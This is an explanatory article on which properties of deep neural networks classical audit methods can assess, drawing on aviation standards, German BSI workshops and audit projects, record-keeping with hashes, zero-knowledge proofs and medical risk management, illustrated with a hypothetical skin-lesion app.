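# Which properties of deep neural networks can be audited with classical methods

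## What does a classical audit need from the system it examines?

In an audit, an independent examiner compares records, procedures and measured results with a stated requirement and gives an opinion on whether they match it. Accountants audit company books, and inspectors audit factories, food producers and airlines. A classical audit uses methods developed for ordinary software, products and organisations.

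A deep neural network is a function of many layers whose numerical parameters are learned from data rather than set by a programmer. Developers now build such networks into systems for driver assistance, biometric identification and medical diagnosis, where a failure can injure someone. In 2022 Germany's information security office, its technical inspection bodies and a Fraunhofer institute judged that classical methods largely suffice for some properties of these systems, such as the traceability of their development, but not for others, such as robustness. The methods fall short where they need information that an auditor can get from ordinary software but not from a trained network.

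### Audit, test, conformity assessment and certification

Modern auditing dates from 1844, when the British Parliament required company directors to give investors audited accounts, as Mökander recounts in *Auditing of AI* (2023). At first, auditors compared past transactions with a fixed baseline. From the 1980s, they also examined an organisation's processes to find risks before they caused losses. AI audits use both approaches. Some give a system inputs and assess its outputs, while others assess the developer's quality management.

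A hypothetical phone app illustrates the difference between a test, an audit, conformity assessment and certification. The app uses a neural network to classify photographs of skin lesions as malignant or benign. A test consists of running the app on photographs with known diagnoses and counting the errors. An audit is an independent check that the maker ran this test as planned, on the photographs listed in the records, and that the error count meets the requirement. Conformity assessment is the whole procedure, by the maker or a third party, that shows whether the app meets the requirements of a law or standard. Certification is a third party's written statement that it does.

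A classical audit depends on evidence that the system's maker holds. Mökander notes that safety auditors rely on the active cooperation of the people they audit and often struggle to get the records they need. He also warns that an audit can become box-ticking and create a false sense of security. The best protection against that is a chain of evidence in which each piece can contradict the next.

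### The chain from requirement to test

Aviation has such a chain. Makers of aircraft software use the guidance in DO-178C to obtain approval, and the standards bodies RTCA in the United States and EUROCAE in Europe issue it jointly. According to *Explicate ’78*, a NASA study of the reasoning behind the document (Holloway and Graydon, 2018), the first edition appeared in 1982, the committee finished the current one in November 2011, and the authorities recognised it in 2013. DO-178C sorts software into five levels by the worst effect of a failure, from A (catastrophic) to E (no effect on safety), and the number of objectives developers must meet falls from A to E.

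Suppose the lesion app had to follow the same discipline, and one of its high-level requirements was "The app analyses a photograph only if it is sharp and bright enough." An auditor could check the app against this requirement. Designers would then refine it into low-level requirements precise enough to write code from: a sharpness score above 0.6 and a mean brightness above 40 on a scale of 0 to 255. A programmer would turn these into a line such as `if sharpness > 0.6 and brightness > 40: analyse(photo)`.

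Trace data connect the three in both directions. An auditor can trace down from the requirements to confirm that each has been implemented, and up from any line of code to find the requirement that justifies it. A line with no such requirement is suspect. According to Electronic Design's *DO-178C Enhances Safety-Critical Avionics Software Development*, tracing stops at the high-level requirements for Level D but must continue to the source code for Levels A to C.

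Next, a second engineer reviews the line against the design and would notice a 4 typed in place of the 40. The auditor can examine the record of that review or read the line directly. Testers then derive test cases from the requirements and run them on the compiled program to check whether it behaves as required.

The tests may still have missed part of the program. Structural coverage measures how much of the code they exercised, and Holloway's *Towards Understanding the DO-178C / ED-12C Assurance Case* describes the coverage each level requires. Level D requires none. At Level C, the tests must execute every statement, and one sharp, bright photograph is enough for the line above. At Level B, every decision must come out both true and false, so the tester adds a blurred, dark photograph. Level A requires modified condition/decision coverage, in which the tests must show that each condition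 independently affects the outcome. That takes three photographs here: one sharp and bright, one blurred but bright, and one sharp but dark.

Holloway insists that coverage analysis checks the tests and is not a test itself. Code that the requirement-based tests never reached indicates a missing test, a missing requirement, or a function nobody asked for. The coverage thresholds are based more on experience than on proof. The official rationale for Level C is that the committee "deemed" statement coverage satisfactory, and the Level A criterion was a compromise that drew on three aircraft programmes.

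DO-178C covers only whether software meets its requirements. Holloway reconstructs the unstated argument that software meeting its requirements is safe if those requirements contain everything that safety needs. A separate safety process must supply complete, written requirements before the software work begins. Holloway and Graydon consider this dependence one of the foundations of the whole scheme.

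### What a deep neural network is

A network consists of many small units, or neurons, in layers. Each unit multiplies its inputs by numbers called weights, adds the products and one further number, the bias, and passes the sum through a simple non-linear function. A common choice sets negative sums to zero:

y = max(0, w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ + b)

Each layer's outputs are the next layer's inputs. The lesion network takes in 224 × 224 × 3 = 150,528 numbers, which are the red, green and blue values of each pixel, and outputs a single number p between 0 and 1. The app labels the lesion "malignant" when p exceeds a threshold, say 0.5.

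Networks of this kind often have more than 100 million weights and biases, so in almost all cases nobody could set them by hand, as Berghoff, Biggio and colleagues (2021) point out in *Towards Auditable AI Systems*. Training sets them. The weights start at random values, and the training program feeds in a photograph whose diagnosis doctors have established. It then computes an error: −ln p if the lesion was malignant, −ln(1 − p) if it was benign. For a malignant lesion, an output of 0.8 gives an error of 0.22 and an output of 0.1 gives 2.30. The program works out for every weight w how the error L would change if w rose slightly, and moves w a small step η in the direction that lowers the error:

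w ← w − η · ∂L/∂w

Training repeats this process many times over many photographs to produce the finished network. Developers split the data into separate sets. They use the training set to adjust the weights and the validation set to choose settings that training doesn't change, such as the number of layers. They hold back the test set until the end, because a network with so many parameters can fit the photographs it trained on and still do badly on new ones.

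The developer chooses the architecture, data, training algorithm and settings, then monitors the results and starts again if they are poor. Berghoff and colleagues say this process relies on intuition and experience, with no standardised procedure, and that developers often take shortcuts by using pre-trained networks and data from outside sources.

### Where the chain breaks

The first difficulty is the requirement, because nobody can write down in pixels what a melanoma looks like. If anyone could, a programmer would code the rule and the app would need no network. Gabreau, Pesquet-Popescu and Kaakai (2021), leaders of the aviation committee on AI, used pedestrian detection in their talk *EUROCAE WG114* as an example of a task that is hard to specify, and asked how datasets might contribute to the specification. In the lesion app, a sentence such as "the app shall recognise malignant lesions"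 states the aim, and thousands of labelled photographs already supply the detail. If they include few lesions on dark skin, the specification has a gap that nobody would find by reading the requirement. Berghoff and colleagues name skin-cancer detection for Black patients as a case where a system may perform well on average and much worse on a subgroup. Holloway's conditional argument then loses its premise, because nobody can show that the photographs contain everything needed for safety.

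Traceability fails next, and more completely. An auditor who asked which requirement the 4,000,000th weight of the lesion network implements would get no answer, because the weight takes part in processing every photograph and its value came out of millions of small steps. Dmitriev, Schumann and Holzapfel (2022), in *Toward Certification of Machine-Learning Systems for Low Criticality Airborne Applications*, went through DO-178C objective by objective and concluded that a trained model cannot meet its traceability objectives. They base this on the assumption that people cannot in practice map automatically tuned parameters to functions, and they do not prove that this must always hold. *Certification of embedded systems based on Machine Learning* (2021) concludes that without tracing, nobody can demonstrate that the implementation is complete.

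According to *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021), developers can still trace a requirement to training data, learning parameters and test cases. The lesion app's maker could show which photographs represent lesions on the scalp and which tests contain them. But the maker cannot trace the requirement to the parts of the network that handle scalps, so it can show that particular examples work but not that the requirement holds in general.

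Code review doesn't solve the problem either. The program that runs the network is a few loops of multiplication and addition, and a reviewer can confirm every line without learning anything about how the network handles lesions, because that depends on the weights, which are stored in a file. DO-178C covers external files that control a program's behaviour, such as configuration tables, and requires the developer to verify all behaviour that results from their contents. Dmitriev and colleagues consider this practical for small, simple tables but impossible for a large network.

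The remaining option is testing. Each of the 150,528 input numbers can take 256 values, so there are 256 to the power 150,528 possible images, or about 10 to the power 362,500. A tester running a billion images a second since the Big Bang would have covered roughly 4 × 10²⁶ of them. The line of code that checks sharpness and brightness takes the same images as input, yet an auditor can learn most of what there is to know about it from a handful of tests, because the code sorts all images into a few groups and treats each group alike. The auditor can find these groups by reading the code, but a trained network contains no such list of groups. Each unit either passes its sum on or outputs zero, and every combination of these states across the network is in effect a separate path through the program. A hundred units already allow up to 2¹⁰⁰ combinations, about 10³⁰.

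Structural coverage is a misleading measure of whether the tests of a neural network missed something. The only branch in a simple network's code checks whether a sum exceeds zero. A single photograph sends many sums through that branch, some positive and some negative, so one test covers both outcomes. Dmitriev and colleagues cite an earlier experiment in which one randomly picked input reached 100% code coverage. In *Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification*, Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer, engineers at two helicopter makers and an avionics company, make the same observation. The lesion network would score 100% even before training, with its random starting weights.

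In the late 2010s researchers tried to adapt code coverage to neural networks by measuring units instead of code. Neuron coverage is the share of units whose output exceeds a chosen threshold for at least one test input. Unlike code coverage, it depends on the weights, but it also saturates quickly. If each photograph independently had a 30% chance of activating each unit, ten photographs would bring the expected coverage to 1 − 0.7¹⁰, or 97%. The measure also ignores which units were active together and whether the final answer was right. A programmer can explain or delete an unexecuted line of code, but no one can tell an auditor what an inactive unit is for, because no requirement specified it. In 2022 Dmitriev and colleagues judged that the new coverage methods were often still in their infancy.

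### The aviation industry's gap analysis

The aviation industry has also concluded that its existing standards cannot be reliably applied to machine learning. In 2019 the standards bodies EUROCAE and SAE International set up a joint committee on AI, which had more than 500 engineers and researchers by early 2021. On 30 April 2021 the committee published a statement of concerns, which SAE titled *Artificial Intelligence in Aeronautical Systems* (AIR6988) and EUROCAE titled *Artificial Intelligence in Aeronautical Safety-Related Systems Statement of concerns* (ER-022). It compares the standards for aircraft software, hardware and systems with the way developers build machine-learning systems, in order to learn, in the words of the EUROCAE version, "how and why existing standards cannot be reliably used".

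The committee later condensed the result into a comparison in SAE International and EUROCAE's *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025). The existing standards assume engineering from knowledge, such as requirements and models, whereas machine learning works from data. They also assume a design made by people for people to read, but the design of a complex model is not directly understandable. Finally, they assume source code that traces to functional requirements, but the low-level design produced by training does not trace to functional needs. Bezzecchi and colleagues add further concerns from the statement, among them whether the training data are sufficient and how to find unintended behaviour that conventional verification would miss.

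This is expert judgement based on a comparison of texts, not on an experiment. It is still credible because the committee's leaders came from companies such as Airbus and Thales, which want machine learning approved and had little reason to invent obstacles. The replacement has been slow to arrive. In its 2021 roadmap, the committee planned a first standard for 2022, but ELISA's *AI-based Tooling* (2026), from a project on Linux in safety-critical systems, gives the end of 2026 as the date for ED-324 / ARP6983.

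Dmitriev and colleagues propose one way to satisfy the existing rules, which is to train the network as part of the work on the whole system and then give it to the software team as a finished design. That design counts as a set of low-level requirements. No Level D objective concerns low-level requirements, so the traceability problem has no effect at that level and the developer can meet every objective. Bezzecchi and colleagues report that the US Federal Aviation Administration has accepted a Level D case for a compact network from Collins Aerospace, which recommends cruising altitudes to a pilot, who makes the decision. The approach works because the Level D objectives don't cover the software's internals, and it is of little use for an app that may tell a patient with melanoma that the lesion is benign.

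### What remains ordinary software

Most of the lesion app is code that programmers wrote, rather than a neural network. This code reads the camera, checks sharpness and brightness, shrinks the picture to 224 by 224 pixels, multiplies the weights, compares p with the threshold and displays the answer. Dmitriev and colleagues state that DO-178C applies to such components without modification. The same classical methods also work for the training script and the programs that collect, label and sort the photographs.

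Faults in these parts can ruin a good network's results. If the training script stores colours in the order red, green, blue and the phone delivers blue, green, red, every lesion reaches the network in the wrong colours. An auditor could catch the fault with a requirement on colour order, a trace from that requirement to the line of code that implements it, and one test. Bezzecchi and colleagues describe a related risk in aviation, where developers train networks on powerful computers and run them on small on-board ones, which can introduce subtle discrepancies between the two versions. An auditor can check for these by running the same photographs through both versions and comparing the outputs.

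The supporting processes also carry over. Planning, configuration management (the control of versions) and quality assurance depend little on the technology, and Dmitriev and colleagues judge their objectives achievable for machine learning at every level, including A. An auditor can establish that the weights file on the phone is the one the maker tested, and that a particular script produced it from a particular set of photographs. But if a clinic had labelled a batch of melanomas "benign", even a faultless script would adjust the weights to repeat the clinic's mistake.

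## Where was the line between auditable and open properties first drawn?

The German judgement of 2022 on what classical methods can audit came out of two one-day workshops in Berlin. Three organisations ran them: the Federal Office for Information Security (BSI), which is Germany's cyber security agency; the TÜV-Verband, the association of the companies that inspect cars, lifts and industrial plant; and the Fraunhofer Heinrich Hertz Institute (HHI), a research institute whose fields include neural networks. According to BSI's web page *Artificial Intelligence*, the agency had set up a centre in 2019 to coordinate the criteria and tools that auditors would need before anyone could issue security certificates for AI.

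### Two workshops and two white papers

The first workshop took place on 6 October 2020, and its white paper appeared in May 2021. In it, Berghoff and colleagues distinguished neural networks from classical software and from "symbolic" AI such as decision trees, which people can build by hand or at least inspect. They concluded that the tools of classical IT were not enough to audit neural networks. This conclusion applied to the technology as a whole. They concentrated on security, safety and robustness, and did not yet compare these properties with others that might be easier to audit.

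They divided the life of a network into five phases (planning, data, training, evaluation and operation), though developers jump back and forth between them. They also warned of trade-offs, since defending a network against attacks can make it less accurate. They advised choosing favourable conditions for each task while investing in research until systems can cope with harder ones. The maker of the lesion app, for example, could accept only photographs taken through a clip-on lens with its own light. Auditors would start with a few critical uses, collect the tools that worked into a modular toolbox, and use that experience to write guidelines and later standards.

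In April 2021 the European Commission published its draft of the AI Act, which stated requirements for high-risk systems in very general terms. The second workshop followed on 26 October 2021 and led to the white paper *From Principles to Practice* (May 2022). In it, Berghoff and colleagues, now a partly different group of 21 authors, estimated that because of the Act, auditors would need working methods within two to three years. They selected the requirements in the draft that were technical, related to security or safety, and open to objective assessment, and arrived at seven properties.

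### The Certification Readiness Matrix

The Certification Readiness Matrix is a table for showing how fully auditors could assess each property. Its columns are the seven properties. Its rows are the phases of the life cycle and the system's embedding in an organisation, a use case and the physical world. Each cell can hold a score from 0 (no auditability) to 10 (full auditability).

For the lesion app, the score in the cell where "traceability" meets the data phase would measure how well an auditor can establish which clinics supplied the photographs and who labelled them. The score applies to the audit methods, not the app. It could be 10 even if the app's maker kept poor records, because an auditor could reliably discover that they were poor.

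The table below paraphrases the white paper's definitions and adds a question about the lesion app to each.

| Property | Definition | Question for the lesion app | Judgement in 2022 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Traceability | Ability to follow design decisions, data, models, training and operation through the life cycle, for example in documents and logs | Which photographs trained version 3? | Largely auditable |
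| Risk management | Finding, analysing and ranking risks, and using resources to make them less likely or less harmful | What did the maker do about missed melanomas? | Largely auditable |
| Performance | Results on the relevant measures | What share of melanomas does the app find? | Partly auditable |
| Robustness | Coping with natural variation in the input, including situations absent from training | Does the app work under a yellow lamp? | Open |
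| Security | Resistance to attacks on integrity, confidentiality and availability, especially attacks specific to AI | Can someone alter a photograph so that a melanoma passes as benign? | Open |
| Safety | Protection of people, organisations and assets from harm | Will patients come to harm by relying on the answer? | Open |
| Interpretability and explainability | People's ability to understand how the system decides | Did the network use the lesion or the ruler beside it? | Open |

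Two of these terms have other meanings elsewhere. In the white paper, "traceability" means keeping records, whereas DO-178C requires links between requirements and code. The maker can record which training run produced a weight even if no requirement explains the weight, so the favourable judgement doesn't contradict the aviation engineers. The white paper uses "robustness" only for natural variation and puts resistance to deliberately altered inputs, which researchers usually call adversarial robustness, under security.

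### Why the authors split the properties this way

Berghoff and colleagues classed traceability and risk management as easy to audit because auditors can largely derive the methods from classical audits. The clearest example came from a talk on companies that build AI for clients. It described MLOps, a set of practices for managing the versions, retraining and operation of trained models, and a Microsoft scale that rates how well an organisation follows them. An auditor can check whether a company records the results of each training run and stores them with the finished model. According to the talk, MLOps directly addresses only traceability and risk management, though it can help indirectly with security or robustness if somebody sets acceptance criteria for them. Even for the easy properties, developers still had no explicit guidance on which results to document and in how much detail.

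For the four open properties, the talks described problems with no agreed method. One on camera systems for cars reported that engineers had no generally accepted procedure for assessing robustness. They often tested against the worst possible input, which might be too strict, and they didn't know how much uncertainty to tolerate. Another described an attacker who puts a sticker on a stop marking on the road so that an automated car drives on. Defences against such attacks usually give only limited protection. The authors thought it unlikely that breakthroughs would make these properties fully auditable in the near future.

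Performance has the least settled place in the scheme. The white paper states the division three times but includes performance only once, qualified by "partly". A talk on biometrics suggests why. Testers can measure how often a face-recognition system accepts the wrong person, and existing standards set limits for that rate. A system can stay below the limit and still accept an impostor who has manipulated the image to fool the network, because the measurement, though sound, covers only the kinds of input the testers used.

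### How much weight the scores can bear

The authors had no detailed scoring rules, so they estimated the scores from experience and intuition and asked readers not to overrate them. They called the matrix a "conceptual heuristic" and said it was not meant as a certification scheme.

They scored the application in each talk separately and then took the highest score for each cell:

S = max(s₁, s₂, …, s₁₀)

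The authors chose the maximum to show what was already possible in principle, but taking the maximum also pushes rough estimates upwards. If the right score for a cell was 5 in all ten talks, and the authors' guesses scattered around it with a standard deviation of 1, the highest of the ten guesses would average about 6.5.

A single unusual system can also determine a cell in the matrix. One talk presented a network for keeping a car in its lane, whose steering part has only 19 neurons. The researchers could identify what each neuron did, which the talk described as impossible for larger deep learning models. If the authors gave this system a high score for interpretability, that score entered the matrix as the maximum, even though it isn't evidence that a lesion network with millions of weights is interpretable. Readers can't check whether this happened because the authors withheld the scores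 for individual talks to avoid misunderstandings.

Four properties still looked open when the authors counted only the best case for each, and this upward bias makes the finding that they were open more credible. But the authors designed the matrix after the workshop, and the speakers had not tried to cover its cells, so a low score could mean that a problem is unsolved or that no speaker discussed the solution. The stated reasons for the division are better evidence than the numbers. The aviation committee's comparison of standards, which did not depend on these talks, also found that existing methods fail where they need a design that people can read.

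The matrix also leaves out bias, data privacy and human oversight. The paper classed them as ethical questions that others needed to cover. Leaving out bias is hard to defend, because an auditor can count the lesion app's errors on dark skin in the same way as its errors overall. At the same workshop, TÜV Austria reported that its audit of a real skin-lesion app had found critical issues with data bias and privacy.

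The authors promised a systematic list of scoring requirements within a year, followed by regular updates. In June 2023, a month after that deadline, von Twickel still used the matrix of May 2022 in *Towards Secure AI Systems* (2023), a presentation for BSI at a European conference. He also announced a third workshop, on generative AI, for that November. In September 2025 BSI still described the workshops as yearly but listed only the white papers of 2021 and 2022. No scoring rules or second edition of the matrix appear to have followed, so nobody can use the matrix as intended, to measure progress since 2022.

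### Fifty requirements and a traffic-sign test

BSI did continue with the other plan, which was to start from particular uses and build a toolbox. In a twelve-month project called AIMobilityAuditPrep, it worked with the car-parts maker ZF and with TÜViT, an IT security company in the TÜV Nord group. BSI's *AIMobilityAuditPrep* (2022) describes the aim as general requirements, test methods and tools for AI in vehicles, limited to certain aspects because the field is varied. A supplement by BSI (2022) prepared practical tests for two driving functions.

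The project produced 50 requirements. *Towards Audit Requirements for AI-Based Systems in Mobility Applications* (Alagarswamy, Berghoff and colleagues) describes how the team derived them from existing standards, above all ISO 26262, which covers the functional safety of road vehicles. ISO 26262 sorts systems into four risk levels by how often a hazard arises, how well people can control it and how badly it can injure them. The team kept this scheme and adapted the standard's requirements to neural networks. For example, the standard recommends comparing a system with the model its designers worked from. Since nobody can read a network's design, the team instead required explanations of its decisions.

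Each requirement calls for a "metric-based" test, an "evidence-based" test, or both. In a metric-based test the auditor runs the system and compares a number with a limit, while in an evidence-based test the auditor examines documents, code and data. The team tried out three requirements on an assistant that shows drivers the current traffic signs. They chose it from ten driving functions because it was simple and cheap to test, although only route planning was less relevant to safety. The network, a common 18-layer design, sorts pictures of German signs into 43 types. Von Twickel reports ordinary accuracy above 99%.

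The first requirement was that performance stay within the allowed worst-case error. The team set the minimum at 90% accuracy in heavy rain and tested the network on 2,580 pictures with rain added by software. The network failed, classifying 2,031 of them (78.7%) correctly. The team then replaced the rain with projected gradient descent, an attack that uses the network's own weights to calculate pixel changes that raise its error. Accuracy fell to 21.4%, so the network failed this test too.

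With so many pictures, chance could hardly explain a gap of 11 points. But the verdict depends on choices that the team made only for illustration. With a limit of 75%, the first failure would have been a pass. Alagarswamy and colleagues say that experts would have to justify the limit and judge whether the artificial rain resembles real rain. The attack had a budget of 0.3. If pixel values ran from 0 to 1 and the budget applied to each of them, as is common, the attack could shift every value by almost a third of its range, which a person would notice. Even a pass in heavy rain would have covered only one bad condition among many.

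The second requirement was that the training, test and evaluation data be independent of each other. Checking this required no calculation. The code showed that the developers had split the pictures into three separate sets before training, so the network passed. But separate files can hold nearly identical pictures, and the team warned against spreading frames from one video over several sets. Photographs of the same mole in different sets would cause the same problem in the lesion app, and an auditor would need patient identifiers in the records to notice it.

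The third audit concerned explanations. The team specified that the network's decision should depend on the figure, colour or shape of the sign. They applied Grad-CAM, which colours the regions of a picture that most influence the output, to 60 pictures of each type. The coloured regions lay in the centre, and the network passed. This evidence is weak because the pictures were cropped around the signs, so almost any classifier would find something useful in the centre. Grad-CAM produces numbers, but people judged the result by looking at the images. The team suggested that a program could measure how much the background contributes, which would make the test stricter.

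The results complicate the 2022 white paper's division between auditable and open properties. Tests of robustness and security, which the white paper called open, produced exact percentages, while the check on the independence of the data relied on records and produced no number. Whether a property can be audited is therefore a separate question from whether it can be measured. An auditor can determine from the records whether the developers split the data before training, but a precise percentage from one kind of rain doesn't establish how robust the network is in general.

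The successor project, AIMobilityAudit, was meant to apply the requirements outside simulation. It was planned to end in September 2024, according to the trade publication B2B Cyber Security. In 2023 von Twickel listed its aims as more complex examples, industrial systems, tests of defences and a technical guideline for vehicle approval. BSI's September 2025 overview of its AI work contained no results from the project.

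### The finance catalogue and the 2026 draft

BSI published its *Test Criteria Catalogue for AI Systems in Finance* on 2 June 2025. The catalogue suggests methods and tools for technical and document-based testing. According to a summary by the consultancy d-fine, it has almost 100 criteria in ten areas, and each criterion comes with requirements and suitable test methods. Another consultancy, iason (2025), adds that an initial questionnaire tailors the examination to the system and its risks, and that a company can apply the catalogue itself or bring in an outside auditor.

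The ten areas include fairness, human oversight and the handling of consent for data, none of which the matrix covered. One can infer from iason's description which areas an auditor would measure. Performance covers correct function, efficiency and overfitting (doing well on training data and worse on new data), so an auditor can test it with numbers. An auditor can also measure how a system handles attacks and unusual inputs, which the catalogue groups under AI security and robustness, as long as the auditor names the attack or input to try. Governance consists of organisational structures, policy reviews and staff competence, which only documents and interviews can show. Development requires technical documentation and a transparent choice of model, which an auditor would also check through documents.

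Other areas need both. An auditor can read in a bank's procedures that an employee reviews each refused loan, but has to examine actual cases to learn whether the employee ever overrules the system. Transparency combines documentation with a technical part, explainability. In a 2025 white paper, BSI questioned whether auditors can rely on explanations that a separate method computes after the network has decided. Physical safety has no area of its own, which makes sense for a bank but would leave a large gap for the lesion app.

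In July 2026 BSI published a draft of the AI Audit and Assurance Assessment Architecture, which is meant for all sectors, and invited comments until 31 August. usd's *A5* (2026), a post by a security consultancy, reports that the method follows BSI's existing scheme for auditing cloud services and the international auditing standard ISAE 3000. The first criteria form a baseline module that does not depend on the technology or the application, so an auditor can apply them to a neural network or a decision tree. A test that needs the network's gradients, such as the attack on the traffic-sign network, would presumably have to come in a later module.

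## Can development records and risk management be audited?

An audit method that fits any technology has to rely on records and procedures, because developers can keep records and follow procedures whatever they build. Traceability and risk management, which Berghoff and colleagues classed as easy to audit, suit such a method, and the auditor doesn't need to understand the network to check them. *AuditMAI* (Waltersdorfer, Sabou and colleagues, 2024) defines auditability as an auditor's ability to obtain accurate, relevant evidence to answer concrete questions about a system. *Can AI be Auditable?* (Verma, Padh and Thelisson, 2025) adds that a system can be auditable even if nobody can explain it, as long as the documents, data and logs are available.

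### Tracing one wrong answer

Suppose the lesion app classified a patient's mole as benign in March, and a biopsy in June showed a melanoma. An auditor can work backwards from that classification to the photographs used to train the network.

The auditor first reads the operating log entry for that day, which gives the time, the app version (3.2), the sharpness and brightness of the photograph, and the network's output, p = 0.31. The photograph passed the quality check, and 0.31 is below the threshold of 0.5, so the code for the quality check and the threshold worked. The fault must lie in the network or in the way the app prepared the picture. If the patient allowed the maker to keep the photograph, the auditor can run version 3.2 on it again and should get 0.31.

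Auditors can use a log to answer a question only if someone planned to record the data it requires. Waltersdorfer and colleagues worked on two industrial projects in which the teams had to refine their audit questions several times. In one, a federal agency used machine learning to extract information from environmental permits. Its staff wanted to know how the system's confidence changed over time and which entries people corrected most often, so the log had to include confidence values and corrections as well as version numbers and times. In the other, a platform for health data, auditors asked whether the system had checked patients' consent, which required a record of each check. If the lesion app's log leaves out the phone model, auditors can't later find out whether one camera causes most of the errors. But logging everything would create a privacy problem, and Waltersdorfer and colleagues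 advise against it.

Someone could have changed the weights file without changing its name, "version 3.2". A cryptographic hash function can reveal such a change. It turns a file of any size into a short string called a hash, which is 64 characters long for the common function SHA-256. Changing a single weight produces a very different hash, and nobody knows a practical way to make two different files with the same hash. If the hash of the weights file on the patient's phone matches the one in the test report, the report is about the network that gave the wrong answer.

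The release approval shows that a named manager accepted the test results, and its date shows whether the manager could have read them before approving the release. The test report links a result, say 95% of melanomas found, to one weights file and one set of test photographs. An auditor who has both can repeat the test to check the 95%.

The next item is the record of the training run. It includes the dataset version, the training settings, such as the step size and the number of passes through the data, and the commit, which identifies one exact state of the source code. With the commit, the auditor can read the code that ran rather than the current version.

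A single hash can cover a whole dataset. For a set of 40,000 labelled photographs, the maker hashes each photograph together with its label, then hashes the results in pairs, and repeats the pairing until one hash remains. This structure is called a Merkle tree, and the final hash is its root. The root changes if anyone replaces a photograph or a label. To show that a particular photograph belongs to the set, the maker needs to supply only 16 further hashes, one for each round of pairing.

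An auditor can't tell from a hash when someone computed it. A maker who removed unfavorable photographs from the test set last week could compute a new root and write it into last year's report. Depositing the root with an outsider before the test would prevent this.

Finally, the auditor reaches the photographs and their labels. The records list each picture's clinic, camera, and diagnosis, and whether the diagnosis came from a biopsy or a doctor's visual examination. The auditor can draw 200 pictures at random and compare their labels with the clinics' pathology reports, as a financial auditor compares ledger entries with invoices. This is probably the most valuable check in the chain, because the maker doesn't control the pathology reports. It could also reveal that the patient has dark skin and that only 300 of the 40,000 photographs show lesions on dark skin.

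### What complete records leave open

The shortage of photographs is a real finding, but it doesn't prove that the shortage caused this error. Even a complete record of the training wouldn't show whether it did. Training on 40,000 photographs, one per step, for 50 passes adjusts each weight 2 million times. A maker who stored every step could list the photographs that pushed a weight up and those that pushed it down. But each step also depended on the values of all the other weights at the time, so the list doesn't explain what the weight does in the finished network.

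The auditor could test the suspicion by adding photographs of dark skin and training again. But training rarely produces the same network twice, even on unchanged data. Part of the variation comes from the random starting weights and the random order of the photographs, and the maker can remove it by recording the seed, the number from which the program generates its random choices. The rest comes from rounding, which depends on the order of the arithmetic. In the common 32-bit number format, 100,000,000 + 1 − 100,000,000 gives 0, because the format cannot store 100,000,001. If the computer subtracts first, it gets 1. A graphics processor divides long sums among thousands of small units, which can finish in a different order each time. These differences are tiny, but each training step builds on the last, so they can grow over 2 million steps.

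Developers can force a fixed order, but this is somewhat slower, and the result usually repeats only on the same hardware with the same software. An auditor who retrains the lesion network on a newer machine should expect a different hash. The link between the training data and the weights is therefore weaker than the link between the weights and the phone. The auditor can recompute the hash of the file on the phone, but has to trust the training log about where the file came from.

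Retraining is still a useful check on that log. If five retrained networks find between 94% and 96% of the melanomas and the maker's network finds 95%, the records plausibly describe how the maker produced it. If the maker's network finds 99%, the auditor should suspect that the records omit something, such as the use of test photographs in training.

The chain of records can also start too late to cover all the training data. Verma and colleagues report that developers often regard documentation as slow and optional, and that datasets from outside vendors are especially prone to poor labelling. Suppose the maker started with a network that another company had trained on pictures from the web, then trained it further on lesions. The hash identifies the downloaded file but not the pictures used to train the original network, and those pictures have no pathology reports. They may include a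 public dermatology archive from which the maker later took its test photographs. The maker's records would correctly show separate training and test sets, but the test would still overstate the network's accuracy because the original network had been trained on the test photographs.

### Proofs that keep the network secret

A maker may refuse to show an auditor photographs of its patients or its network's weights, which are trade secrets. *Show Me You Comply... Without Showing Me Anything* (Scaramuzza, Ferreira et al., 2025) proposes a framework for audits with zero-knowledge proofs, which let one party convince another that a statement is true without revealing anything else. In the paper's example, a bank proves to an auditor that its approved network calculated certain credit scores, without revealing the network.

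For the lesion app, the maker would first give the auditor the hash of its weights and the Merkle root of the approved test photographs. It would then rewrite the network's calculation as a long series of additions and multiplications, known as a circuit. Setting negative sums to zero doesn't fit this form, so the maker handles it with a table of permitted inputs and outputs. The proof shows that the maker knows a secret w for which

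C(x, w) = y

where C is the circuit, x is the public information, including the hash and the root, w contains the weights, and y is the network's answer. A maker who used other weights could not produce a valid proof, because they would not match the hash. The auditor checks the proof without ever seeing w.

Scaramuzza and colleagues measured the computing time this protection takes on a workstation with 48 GB of memory. For a small credit network with 7,800 parameters, making a proof took 0.74 seconds and checking it took 0.15 seconds. An image network with 3.5 million parameters and the same input size as the lesion network took about 7.8 seconds per photograph, so a test on 10,000 photographs would take almost 22 hours. That is slow but practical for an occasional audit, the use that Scaramuzza and colleagues recommend.

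The 7.8 seconds need confirmation. A network with 415,000 parameters took just as long, although the larger of the two performs 30 times as many multiplications. Scaramuzza and colleagues explain that the software padded both circuits to the same size, but they ran each image network only once. The proof applies to a version of the network with rounded numbers. They put the rounding error at up to one part in a thousand, which could lift an output of 0.4998 above the threshold of 0.5.

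A more serious weakness is that the proof covers only the files behind the hash, not the service that patients use. A maker could prove everything about its approved network and run a different one on its servers. Scaramuzza and colleagues recall the Volkswagen scandal of 2015, in which cars' software behaved differently under test. To rule out such a switch, the maker would need a further safeguard, such as hardware that attests which program is running. If the network runs on the phone, an ordinary hash of the downloaded file is enough.

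Proofs about training would be more useful for traceability, since they could strengthen the weak link between the data and the weights. Scaramuzza and colleagues describe ZKAudit, a system by Waiwitlikhit and colleagues that verifies properties of the training and the data without revealing the data or the weights. But a proof that the maker trained the network on a certain dataset doesn't show that the labels are correct, so the auditor still needs the pathology reports to check them.

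### How the risk management procedure works

Risk management also produces records, but these contain estimates of future harm as well as facts about the past. The relevant standard for the lesion app is ISO 14971, which covers risk management for medical devices and defines risk as the combination of the probability of harm and its severity. It states requirements that an auditor can check one by one. The newer ISO/IEC 23894 covers risk management for AI in any sector, but it offers only guidance.

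The maker begins by identifying hazards in normal use and foreseeable misuse. The app might miss a melanoma, a false alarm might lead to a needless biopsy, or a patient might photograph the wrong mole. An auditor can check who helped draw up the list and whether it includes known complaints about similar apps, but can't prove that it is complete. The maker then rates the severity of each harm, which requires a dermatologist but no knowledge of the network. A missed melanoma, for example, goes in the highest class because it can kill.

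Probability is harder, so the maker breaks it into parts. Suppose 1 photograph in 200 shows a melanoma, the network misses 5% of melanomas, and 20% of the patients with a missed melanoma suffer serious harm because they delay treatment:

P(harm) = 0.005 × 0.05 × 0.2 = 0.00005

This comes to 50 people per million photographs. ISO 14971 sets no limit but requires the maker to define the acceptable risk in advance. If the maker's limit is 40 per million, the maker must reduce the risk.

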